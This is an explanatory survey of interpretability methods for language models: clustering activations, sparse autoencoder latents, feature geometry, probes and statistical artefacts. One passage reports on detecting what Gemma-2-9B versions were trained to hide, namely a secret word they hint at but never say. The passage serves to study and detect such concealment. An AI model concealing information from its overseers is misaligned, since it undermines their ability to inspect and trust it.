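*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) used clustering to compare two ways of helping a model answer multiple-choice questions. One is to put a few solved examples in the prompt, and the other is to train the model further on such questions. The researchers took about 9,200 questions in 57 subjects from the MMLU benchmark and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt.

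The researchers' density-based method estimates how crowded the space is around each activation and looks for peaks in density. It counts two neighbouring peaks as separate clusters only if the dip between them is deeper than chance would explain. The method first estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy, which here was at most about 22. This makes density estimates more feasible than if the activations filled all 4,096 dimensions, though the researchers note that 22 dimensions is near the limit of what is reliable.

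With no examples in the prompt, the clusters in Llama-3-8B matched the subjects poorly, with an adjusted Rand index below 0.27. With five examples, the index rose to 0.82 in an early layer, where more than 80% of the members came from one subject in 75 of the 77 clusters. Related subjects, such as medicine and biology or physics and chemistry, also lay close together.

Part of this improvement may come from repeated text. The benchmark supplies only five examples per subject, so all the five-example prompts for a subject would contain the same examples, possibly in a different order. That alone might make their activations similar, particularly in early layers. Plate raised the same kind of concern about Elman's word averages.

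Further training mainly affected later layers, where four or five large clusters formed, most of them dominated by a single answer letter. The index for answer letters reached about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B and 0.45 in the 70-billion-parameter version. When the models were given examples in the prompt instead of further training, the index stayed below 0.05 in the smaller model but reached 0.35 to 0.40 in the larger one. The same questions can therefore form different groups at different depths, so clustering only one layer may mislead an analyst.

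Rumbelow used exemplar partitioning to study instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The data were 1,176 harmful requests from five safety benchmarks and 1,176 harmless ones from a general set of instructions. Rumbelow partitioned the activations at the last token of each prompt without using the labels, then counted how many harmful requests fell in regions that contained no harmless ones. The table includes layers with similar numbers of regions before and after tuning, because smaller regions are more likely to contain only one kind of request by chance.

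| Data clustered | Number of regions | Harmful requests in wholly harmful regions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B before tuning, layer 13 | 49 | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B after tuning, layer 8 | 57 | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B after tuning, best layer | 162 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before tuning, layer 13 | 59 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after tuning, layer 10 | 65 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after tuning, best layer | 161 | 100% |
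| Word counts, without a model | 161 | 27% |

When the number of regions was similar, tuning roughly doubled the share of harmful requests in regions of their own. The near-perfect shares come from the best layers, which also have more regions. But region size alone can't explain them, because shuffling the labels reduced the pre-tuning shares almost to zero, and clustering word and word-pair counts gave a share of only 27%.

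The last comparison shows that shared vocabulary alone doesn't produce the separation. But harmful requests written for a benchmark might also differ from everyday instructions in tone, length or sentence structure, and a tuned model's activations might reflect those differences as well as the harm. A stricter test would use harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

The requests are grouped differently in the two tuned models, but many of the regions correspond. Gemma has 37 wholly harmful regions with about 32 requests each, while Llama has 91 with about 13 each. Rumbelow took the exemplar request of each harmful Gemma region, found the Llama region that contained it, and then found the Gemma region that contained the Llama region's exemplar. At the best layers, this was the original region in 25 of the 37 cases, compared with about three when the requests were paired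 at random.

The clusters don't predict refusals. Nearly all the harmful requests that the models answered were in regions that contained only harmful requests: 75 of 78 for the tuned Llama and 32 of 34 for Gemma.

Clustering can also help find what a model has learned to hide. Other researchers had trained 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B to give clues about a secret word without ever saying it. Rumbelow recorded activations from each version and from the original model on the same conversations, at two formatting tokens before the replies. Regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original were candidates for the secret. To interpret a region, Rumbelow listed the words whose stored vectors were most similar to its average direction.

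In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one candidate region had the secret among its top four words. In two more, the top words were related to the secret, for example "novels" for "book". In the last two, "rock" and "salt", no region was recognisably connected to the secret.

The 19 successes are an upper limit on what an analyst would achieve without knowing the answer, because Rumbelow used the secret to choose the most relevant region from the list. A simple rule of checking only the two regions where the trained version's activations were most overrepresented put the secret among the top four words in 13 versions. The method can narrow a search considerably, but the analyst would still have to recognise which of those words was the secret. For "chair", the most overrepresented region pointed to words like "Sure" and "OK".

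### How well clusters match known categories

Language should be an easy test for clustering because, as described earlier, some individual neurons are active almost only on text in one language. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) generated 500 prompts in each of 20 languages and clustered them by their SAE latents at the first layer of a Gemma-2 model. Their graph method links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, then looks for communities with many internal links and few external ones.

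| Method | Adjusted Rand index | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Graph communities | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| k-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |

The graph method matched the languages best, but only modestly. It also had the lowest silhouette score, and an analyst who chose a method by that score would have picked the one that matched the languages worst. Following links between neighbours probably helps because it can keep a language in one cluster even when its activations form a long or irregular shape, which k-means would split.

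In a smaller run with 17 languages and 200 prompts each, the index fell to about 0.03 or lower at every setting. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to having less data. The large number of clusters also lowers the index. The default setting produced 271 clusters, or about 16 per language. Even if none of them mixed languages and all were the same size, the index would be only about 0.10. The actual value was 0.024, so the clusters must also have mixed languages.

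Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used the language labels to compare latents one at a time, and found some that were clearly more active in particular language families. The blurred result from clustering all the latents together therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to represent language. With thousands of latents, most of the distance between two prompts can come from their topic rather than their language.

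The match was weaker still for the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) averaged the activations in each sentence of the model's reasoning and grouped these averages into 12 clusters with k-means. It then compared the clusters with labels for each sentence's role, such as reading the environment or solving the problem. The normalised mutual information was 0.131, where 0 means the clusters and labels are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN, found more compact clusters but left out 77.1% of the sentences as noise.

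The study therefore numbered the clusters instead of naming them. The clusters were still informative, because some became more common and others less common around the point where the model committed to an action. Clusters can reflect a real change in a model's activity without matching the categories a person would choose.

### Why the strongest property wins

Clustering works with the distance between whole activations, so the properties that contribute most to that distance determine the groups. Rumbelow illustrates this with words for colours. Suppose that the activation at such a word is a sum of three parts: a large one for the colour, a smaller one for the language and a still smaller one for the word's grammatical role. To put numbers on this, let the parts have lengths 4, 2 and 1, and let all the different colours, languages and roles point in perpendicular directions. The distance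 between two activations then depends on what differs:

- Grammatical role only: √(1² + 1²) = 1.4
- Language only: √(2² + 2²) = 2.8
- Language and role: √(2.8² + 1.4²) = 3.2
- Colour only: √(4² + 4²) = 5.7

With three colours, two languages and two roles, there are 12 possible combinations. Exemplar partitioning would group them as follows:

| Distance threshold | Regions | What the members of a region share |
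|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Colour |
| 2 | 6 | Colour and language |
| 1 | 12 | Colour, language and role |

No threshold separates French and English into one region each. At a threshold of 4, every region contains both French and English words. At 2, French is split into three regions, one for each colour. At 1, it is split into six, and making the regions finer only adds more combinations.

A labelled comparison avoids this difficulty. If the combinations are equally common, the average French activation and the average English one contain the same mixture of colours and roles. Subtracting one average from the other cancels that mixture and leaves the difference between the languages. A probe along that direction separates the two languages perfectly.

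K-means follows a slightly different rule. It searches for the split that most reduces the total squared distance to the centroids, so the number of values a property has matters as well as its strength. In this example, k-means with two clusters would separate one colour from the other two. If there were ten colours instead of three, it would split the words by language, since each colour would account for a smaller part of the variation. K-means can therefore split by a weaker property, but only if the stronger ones are divided among enough values.

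Fifteen independent yes-or-no properties have 32,768 combinations, about as many as the regions in the largest mixture of factor analysers. A method that adds features together could represent the same properties with fifteen directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that a mixture of factor analysers assumes each activation comes from exactly one region, so it can't represent several independent factors at once. In that study, the mixture's reconstructions levelled off at a score of about 0.47.

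The loadings partly get around this. In a region for the colour red, one direction might separate French from English. But each region has its own loadings, and the model doesn't connect the French direction in the red region with the one in the blue region. The analyst would have to discover that both represent the same property.

Rumbelow checked the effect in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using its activations at the final colour in 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red". A coarse partition produced exactly three regions, one for each final colour. A finer one separated the six ordered pairs of colours almost perfectly. Neither partition had a region for all the prompts with blue in brackets. The activations still contained information about the weaker colour, because in the coarse partition the nearest region always matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the colour in brackets.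 Recording the distances to several regions therefore preserves more information than recording only the nearest region.

When clustering splits a concept across several regions, it isn't always clear whether the method has failed. Suppose one region contains happy passages about sunshine and another contains happy passages about food. Neither region covers happiness in general, so an analyst who found only one would miss many examples. But the model might have learned two separate representations that a person would describe with the same word. An analyst can't distinguish these cases from the clusters alone. A first check would be to train a probe for happiness on the sunshine passages and test it on the food passages.

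An analyst can often stop a strong property from dominating the clusters by holding it constant. In ordinary text, the current word varies and accounts for many of the clusters. In the studies of harmful requests and secret words, all the activations came from the same formatting tokens, so the current word could not separate them and weaker properties became visible. If the property can't be held constant, the analyst can subtract its average contribution. In the colour example, subtracting the mean activation for each colour leaves language as the largest difference, and partitioning the remainder would give one region for French and one for English. This subtraction requires knowing the dominant property. Rumbelow suggests a method that wouldn't, which is to subtract the nearest neighbouring regions from a region's average direction, but hasn't yet tested it.

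## What is missed when SAE latents are judged one at a time?

The studies in the last section grouped inputs, but researchers also group SAE latents, because an SAE often spreads one category over several of them. A broad latent can split into narrower ones, a specific latent can take over some of a general latent's cases, or the category may vary in a way that no single direction can represent. Scoring latents one at a time may then underestimate how much the SAE has learned about the category.

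### Splitting and absorption

Latents split as dictionaries get larger. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), an SAE may have separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that indicate a word's first letter. One SAE had separate latents for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". To detect such splits, they added latents to a k-sparse probe one at a time and checked whether its F1 score rose by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that belong to the category, with recall, the share of the category's cases that the detector flags:

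F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This kind of split does little harm, because both latents are easy to recognise and an analyst can add them together.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, one latent is active on most words that begin with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. Deleting the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than deleting any other latent. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the latent's component along a linear probe's direction for "begins with s". The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter.

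SAE training causes absorption because it rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many latents. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 words begin with "s" and that 50 of these are "short". Suppose also that beginning with "s" and being the word "short" each add a direction of length 1 to the activation, and that the two directions are perpendicular. Without absorption, the word "short" needs two latents, each with a strength of 1. With absorption, the "short" latent points along the sum of the two directions, so it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of √2.

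| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Words that activate the "begins with s" latent | 250 | 200 |
| Words that activate the "short" latent | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of all strengths | 300 | 271 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the "begins with s" latent | 100% | 80% |
| F1 of the "begins with s" latent | 1 | 0.89 |
| AUROC of the "begins with s" latent | 1 | 0.90 |

Absorption lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy, whether the penalty depends on the number of active latents or on their total strength. The SAE as a whole keeps the first-letter information, since a word begins with "s" whenever either the general latent or a specific one is active. But if specific latents replaced the general latent on 90% of the "s" words, the general latent's AUROC would fall to 0.55, and an analyst might conclude that the SAE had no information about first letters.

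Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on simulated data with these proportions and got the absorbed solution. When the two properties occurred independently, the SAE learned a clean latent for each. In real models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, with more in SAEs that had larger dictionaries or fewer active latents per token. Their measure probably understates the problem because it counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. But it covers only first letters, so it doesn't show how often absorption affects categories such as harmful requests.

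### Features that need more than one dimension

A latent's strength measures position along one line. The days of the week form a cycle, and a line can't represent a cycle without putting two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

An SAE could represent any position on a circle exactly with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, with at most two active at a time. But the sparsity penalty favours using one latent at a time, and keeping the error within 10% of the circle's radius would then need 32 latents spaced around it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove more generally, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, that if fewer latents can be active at once than the feature has dimensions, the number of latents required grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

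Neighbouring latents on such a circle would point in similar directions, so clustering the directions might recover the circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried this on SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They clustered the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations using only the latents in one cluster, and projected the results onto pairs of principal components.

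They then tested whether each two-dimensional cloud of points could be reduced to simpler features. The cloud might combine two independent features, such as latitude and longitude. To check for this, they rotated the axes to minimise the mutual information between the two coordinates, which is zero when knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other. For points on a circle it never reaches zero, because knowing the horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical ones. The cloud might instead be a mixture of features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Many points would then have a value of zero on one of the features, so they also looked for the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points. A cloud that can't be reduced should have high mutual information at every rotation and few points in any band.

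In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Their clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score that combined the two tests. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these clusters by eye, so the ranking shows that the tests can detect a circle, but not that an analyst would find one by using them. With another way of combining the tests, the months fell to 105th. The researchers couldn't explain why they had found so few interpretable examples.

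Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the order of the days is the important finding. Even a perfect description of every latent would show only that latents for Monday and Tuesday exist, not that they are neighbours. The paper also suggests that other arrangements may be common but harder to see than a circle in two dimensions. Few interpretable clusters have been found so far, so this suggestion has little support.

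Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average value. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has a circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

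### A ring or seven spokes

When Engels and colleagues added "very early" or "very late" to a day, its activation moved towards the previous or next day, which they took as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but interpreted them differently. Adding clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

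Prompts that were ambiguous between two days didn't fill the gaps in the ring either. As prompts became less definite about the day, activations mostly moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring.

This weakens the weekday circle as an example of something single latents can't represent. Seven latents could describe seven spokes, where the active latent gives the day and its strength gives the distance from the centre, though they would still leave out the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

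In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied several concepts with a wider range of values, including colours, temperatures and years. They trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, and on average these spread a concept over many more latents than its number of dimensions requires. Some of the latents for years respond to the last digit, so they are active once every ten years, and others respond to the decade. Identifying a particular year, such as 1984, requires both kinds.

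### Which latents belong together

Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways of grouping latents without labels. They took the three main latents for each of the concepts colours, days and temperature. The cosine similarity of the latents' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used for clustering, failed to separate the concepts. Measures based on which latents are active together did better. The test used only nine latents, but a plausible reason for the result is that latents that cover different parts of a concept don't have to point in similar directions.

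One of the better measures comes from the Ising model in physics, which gives each combination of active and inactive latents a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum over i of hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j tend to be active together, after allowing for all the others. A strongly negative Jᵢⱼ is also informative. Latents for Monday and Tuesday, for example, would rarely be active on the same token. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

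On a larger scale, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether latents that are active in the same passages also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents were active in each block of 256 tokens. They tried five measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient matched the directions best. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

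φ = (*m*₁₁*m*₀₀ − *m*₁₀*m*₀₁) / √(*m*₁*m*₀*n*₁*n*₀)

Here *m*₁₁ counts the blocks in which both latents are active, *m*₀₀ those in which neither is, and *m*₁₀ and *m*₀₁ those in which only one is. Under the root, *m*₁ and *m*₀ count the blocks in which the first latent is active and inactive, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ do the same for the second. If two latents are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, chance alone would give 10 shared blocks and a φ of 0, while 50 shared blocks would give a φ of 0.44. The latents would agree in 82% of blocks in the first case and 90% in the second, a much smaller contrast, because rare latents agree mostly by being inactive.

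Clustering the latents by φ into two groups separated code and mathematics from ordinary English. With three groups, the English latents split roughly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues used two tests to compare these groups with the latents' directions. First, they clustered the latents again by cosine similarity and measured the agreement between the two clusterings, corrected for chance. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above a baseline in which they shuffled the cosine-based cluster labels. Second, they trained a logistic regression to predict a latent's group from its direction. The result was 74 standard deviations above a baseline in which they replaced the directions with random ones.

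Such figures rule out chance, but the match may still be weak, because with 16,000 latents even a weak relationship is highly statistically significant. The groups are also very broad. They show that an SAE's dictionary is organised by topic, but not that a group of latents can detect a category that the individual latents miss.

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, a smaller study, applies density-based clustering to SAE directions from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. One cluster had 17 latents for compass directions, including four for "north" alone. Another had 11 latents that were active mainly in recipes. Automatic descriptions of some of these latents mentioned only punctuation or numbers, so an analyst reading them one at a time would have missed the connection with cooking. But the method left more than 90% of Gemma's latents unclustered as noise, and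 about 65% even in GPT-2's best layer. The study presents selected clusters and doesn't measure how many of the others make sense.

### Whether better dictionaries solve the problem

Larger dictionaries cause splitting and absorption, but an SAE with too few latents has the opposite fault of mixing correlated features together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

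Suppose the SAE in the earlier example has room for only one latent. Pointing it along "begins with s" leaves an average squared error of 0.050 per word, all of it from the word "short". Adding about a quarter as much of the "short" direction as of the "begins with s" direction reduces the error to 0.038. SAEs trained on simulated data with these proportions learned almost exactly this mixture. The latent then no longer measures only the first letter. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't correct this, because the tilt doesn't make the latent active more often.

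To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learn, the old latents' directions should change as the new ones take over those parts. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it occurred in every SAE tested, even with 65,536 latents.

Matryoshka SAEs try to avoid absorption by training nested dictionaries, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, so the first latents have to cover general concepts without relying on specific ones. But the inner dictionaries are small, which makes hedging worse. Chanin and colleagues found that giving each inner dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several test scores over both ordinary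 and standard Matryoshka SAEs, though it didn't eliminate absorption or hedging. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the five types that Bhalla and colleagues tested, so nesting doesn't seem to prevent a curved concept from being split up either.

A more direct approach is to build groups into the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* does this for vision models by grouping latents into blocks. For each input, the method selects a few blocks and lets all the latents in them vary freely. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that this allows a whole colour circle to switch on as one unit.

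Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar method for language models. In Mistral-7B, they compared the units that respond to names of months. The 12 main latents of an ordinary SAE supplied 28% of the activation, while two groups in the new dictionary supplied 67%, one of which contained all the months in a ring. Part of this difference arises because a group has several dimensions and a latent has one. The comparison on GPT-2 is more informative because both methods had the same budget. The grouped dictionary had less absorption and predicted category members better from a few numbers, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

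That loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to SAEs choosing the sparsest description of each activation separately, with no reward for describing similar activations in the same way. Penalizing inconsistency reduced both problems without worsening reconstruction.

Dictionaries that arrange latents in a hierarchy are harder to assess, because researchers haven't agreed on what a good hierarchy is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, proposed requirements for one and tested current SAEs on image data. The latents were usually suitable for building a sensible hierarchy, but the methods had difficulty arranging them into one.

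## When is the apparent group structure an artefact?

Methods that combine thousands of features can also find groups that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 brain imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested so many voxels that some passed by chance, and correcting for the number of tests removes that error. Probes, clustering algorithms and SAEs can go wrong in ways that this correction doesn't fix.

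### Probes that can fit any labels

A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has 4,097 adjustable numbers, counting the offset. With up to 4,097 training examples, the probe can give every example exactly the score the analyst wants, whatever the labels are, provided the examples are in general position (no three on one line, no four on one plane, and so on for higher dimensions). Activations nearly always meet this condition unless some prompts are repeated.

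A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 covers larger samples too. There are 2ⁿ ways to label *n* points with two labels. If the points are in general position in *d* dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

2 × sum over *k* from 0 to *d* of (*n* − 1 choose *k*)

For three points in a plane, this gives all 8 labellings. For the four corners of a square, it gives 14 of the 16, and the two exceptions give adjacent corners different labels. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate every labelling of 4,097 points and half the labellings of 8,194. The separable share drops abruptly, from nearly all labellings of 7,800 points to fewer than one in 100,000 labellings of 8,600 points.

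Perfect accuracy on 400 training examples is therefore not evidence of group structure, since the probe would do just as well if the labels were chosen by coin toss. The basic check is to measure accuracy on examples the probe has not seen, where coin-toss labels give about 50%. This works only if the test examples are new. If an analyst writes five paraphrases of each sentence and splits them randomly between the training and test sets, most test sentences will have a near-copy in the training set.

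Choosing the best result on the test set can also make chance look like group structure. Suppose an analyst trains a probe on each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and tests them all on the same 200 examples. If the layers gave independent results, the best would reach 57 or 58% by chance, above the 56% that would be significant for a single probe. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but it is hard to calculate.

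Shuffling the labels avoids that calculation. The analyst assigns the labels to the examples at random, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and does this many times. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 0.001.

### Control tasks

A probe can pass both checks by memorising each word's usual label, such as noun for "table". Most words in a test sentence also occur in the training sentences, so this probe will do well even if the activations contain nothing about grammar. Shuffling doesn't expose this, because it gives each occurrence of "table" its own random label, which leaves no consistent label to memorise.

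Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter comparison. They probed the language model ELMo for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

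| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe beats the plain linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units removes much of its capacity to memorise and barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

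Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on a version whose context-processing layers had random weights. The second layer beat the random version by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 points in selectivity (31.4 against 20.6), which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity on the second layer.

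*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One reason is that activations contain the word's identity, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, so a probe that needs many examples or a complex rule scores worse.

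Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline in 2026. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on one task, because its size depends on how the analyst designs the control. If the inputs are whole prompts instead of words, an equivalent control would give every prompt built from the same template the same random label.

### Clusters in pure noise

Suppose an analyst draws 200 numbers from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then runs k-means with two clusters. The algorithm splits the numbers at a point near 0. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, and the standard deviation within each half is only 0.6. A t-test between the clusters gives a t-statistic of about 19, although there are no groups. The test is valid only if the groups are defined without using the numbers being tested, but k-means used those numbers to separate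 the clusters.

A fresh sample doesn't solve this. If the analyst draws 200 new numbers and assigns each to the nearer centroid, they split into the same two halves, and the t-statistic is again about 19. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) explains that the assignment step uses the new values to form the groups, just as the clustering used the old ones.

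Their remedy is to compare the observed difference only with differences that would have led to the same clusters. They slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means, leave everything else fixed, and rerun the clustering at each distance φ. If S is the set of distances at which the same two clusters come back, the p-value is

*p* = P(φ ≥ observed distance, given that φ is in S)

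with the probability calculated as if the two true means were equal. In one of their simulated examples, the clusters were 4 apart and came back at any distance above 2.8. The right comparison is then with other distances above 2.8. An ordinary test would compare 4 with all distances from zero upwards, which makes it look far more unusual than it is.

Gao and colleagues compared the ordinary and selective tests on 600 blood cells of a single type, described by the activity of 500 genes. They used hierarchical clustering to divide the cells into three clusters. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they used 200 cells from each of three types, the clusters nearly matched the types and all the selective p-values were below 10⁻²⁷.

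The method can miss real differences. On penguin measurements, it gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked well separated. It also assumes normally distributed noise with a known covariance. Gao and colleagues estimated the covariance of 500 genes from 9,303 other cells, and estimating it for 4,096 coordinates would take far more data.

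Chen and Witten (2022) extended the test to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapted it to one feature at a time. This version suits an analyst who has clustered activations and wants to know which features differ between the clusters.

Even a valid test of means doesn't show that the activations form clumps, because the two ends of a smooth gradient also have different means. To test for clumps, an analyst can fit a single Gaussian to the data, simulate many data sets from it, and cluster each one in the same way as the real data. The clusters in the real data count as evidence only if they are tighter than the simulated ones. In the two-streak example, the k-means split leaves about 39% of the total squared distance within its clusters, the same share as when k-means splits a single Gaussian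 with the same covariance. The comparison therefore correctly rejects the split, but it doesn't reveal the two real streaks, because k-means didn't separate them. A significant result doesn't prove that there are several groups either, because a single cloud with a non-Gaussian shape can also produce one.

Another check is to cluster several samples and see whether the clusters agree. K-means cuts a round cloud in a different direction each time. In two dimensions, the adjusted Rand index between two such cuts averages about a third, and in thousands of dimensions it is close to zero. Unstable clusters are therefore suspect, but stable ones can also be wrong. K-means would split the two streaks the same wrong way in every sample.

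### Groups that differ in something else

Two groups of prompts can have activations that really do separate, but for a different reason than the analyst thinks. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and 900 of the harmful prompts are long and 900 of the harmless ones are short. A probe that detects only length will classify 90% of them correctly. It will do about as well on held-out prompts, because they have the same imbalance, and much better than a probe trained on shuffled labels.

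An analyst can check for an artefact by training a classifier on length or word counts alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the activations contain anything more. On the AxBench concepts, for instance, word counts beat the best single SAE latent. If the classifier does much worse, as when Rumbelow clustered harmful requests by their words, the analyst has ruled out only the length or word counts it used as the explanation.

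A more direct check is to match the prompts. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour's python?" have similar lengths and share most of their words, but only the second describes harm to an animal. Matching also has limits, since writers can match only the properties they think of. With existing data, the analyst can look at the exceptions to the correlation between length and harm. In the example, the length detector is wrong on all 200 short harmful and long harmless prompts, so a probe that does well on those must be using something other than length.

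If matching is impractical, the analyst can shuffle labels only among examples that share the suspected property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it when copied into a run that answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, so position alone does not explain their performance. The average gain in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

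Agreement between two models is vulnerable to the same problem. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, studied a method from neuroscience that compares two systems by correlating their distances between pairs of inputs. They built two artificial systems, one based on the distance between inputs and the other on the angle between them. The systems appeared very similar on pictures of birds and bicycles, represented by points in a plane, but not on pictures of dogs and aeroplanes. The researchers warn that cross-validation and statistical correction may not remove such confounds, particularly unknown ones.

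The warning applies to Rumbelow's match between the harmful regions of Gemma and Llama, since both models could be grouping the requests by topic. Running the same comparison between each model and a clustering of the requests' word counts would help to show whether they are.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the directions that detect latents and once using the directions that rebuild the activation. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

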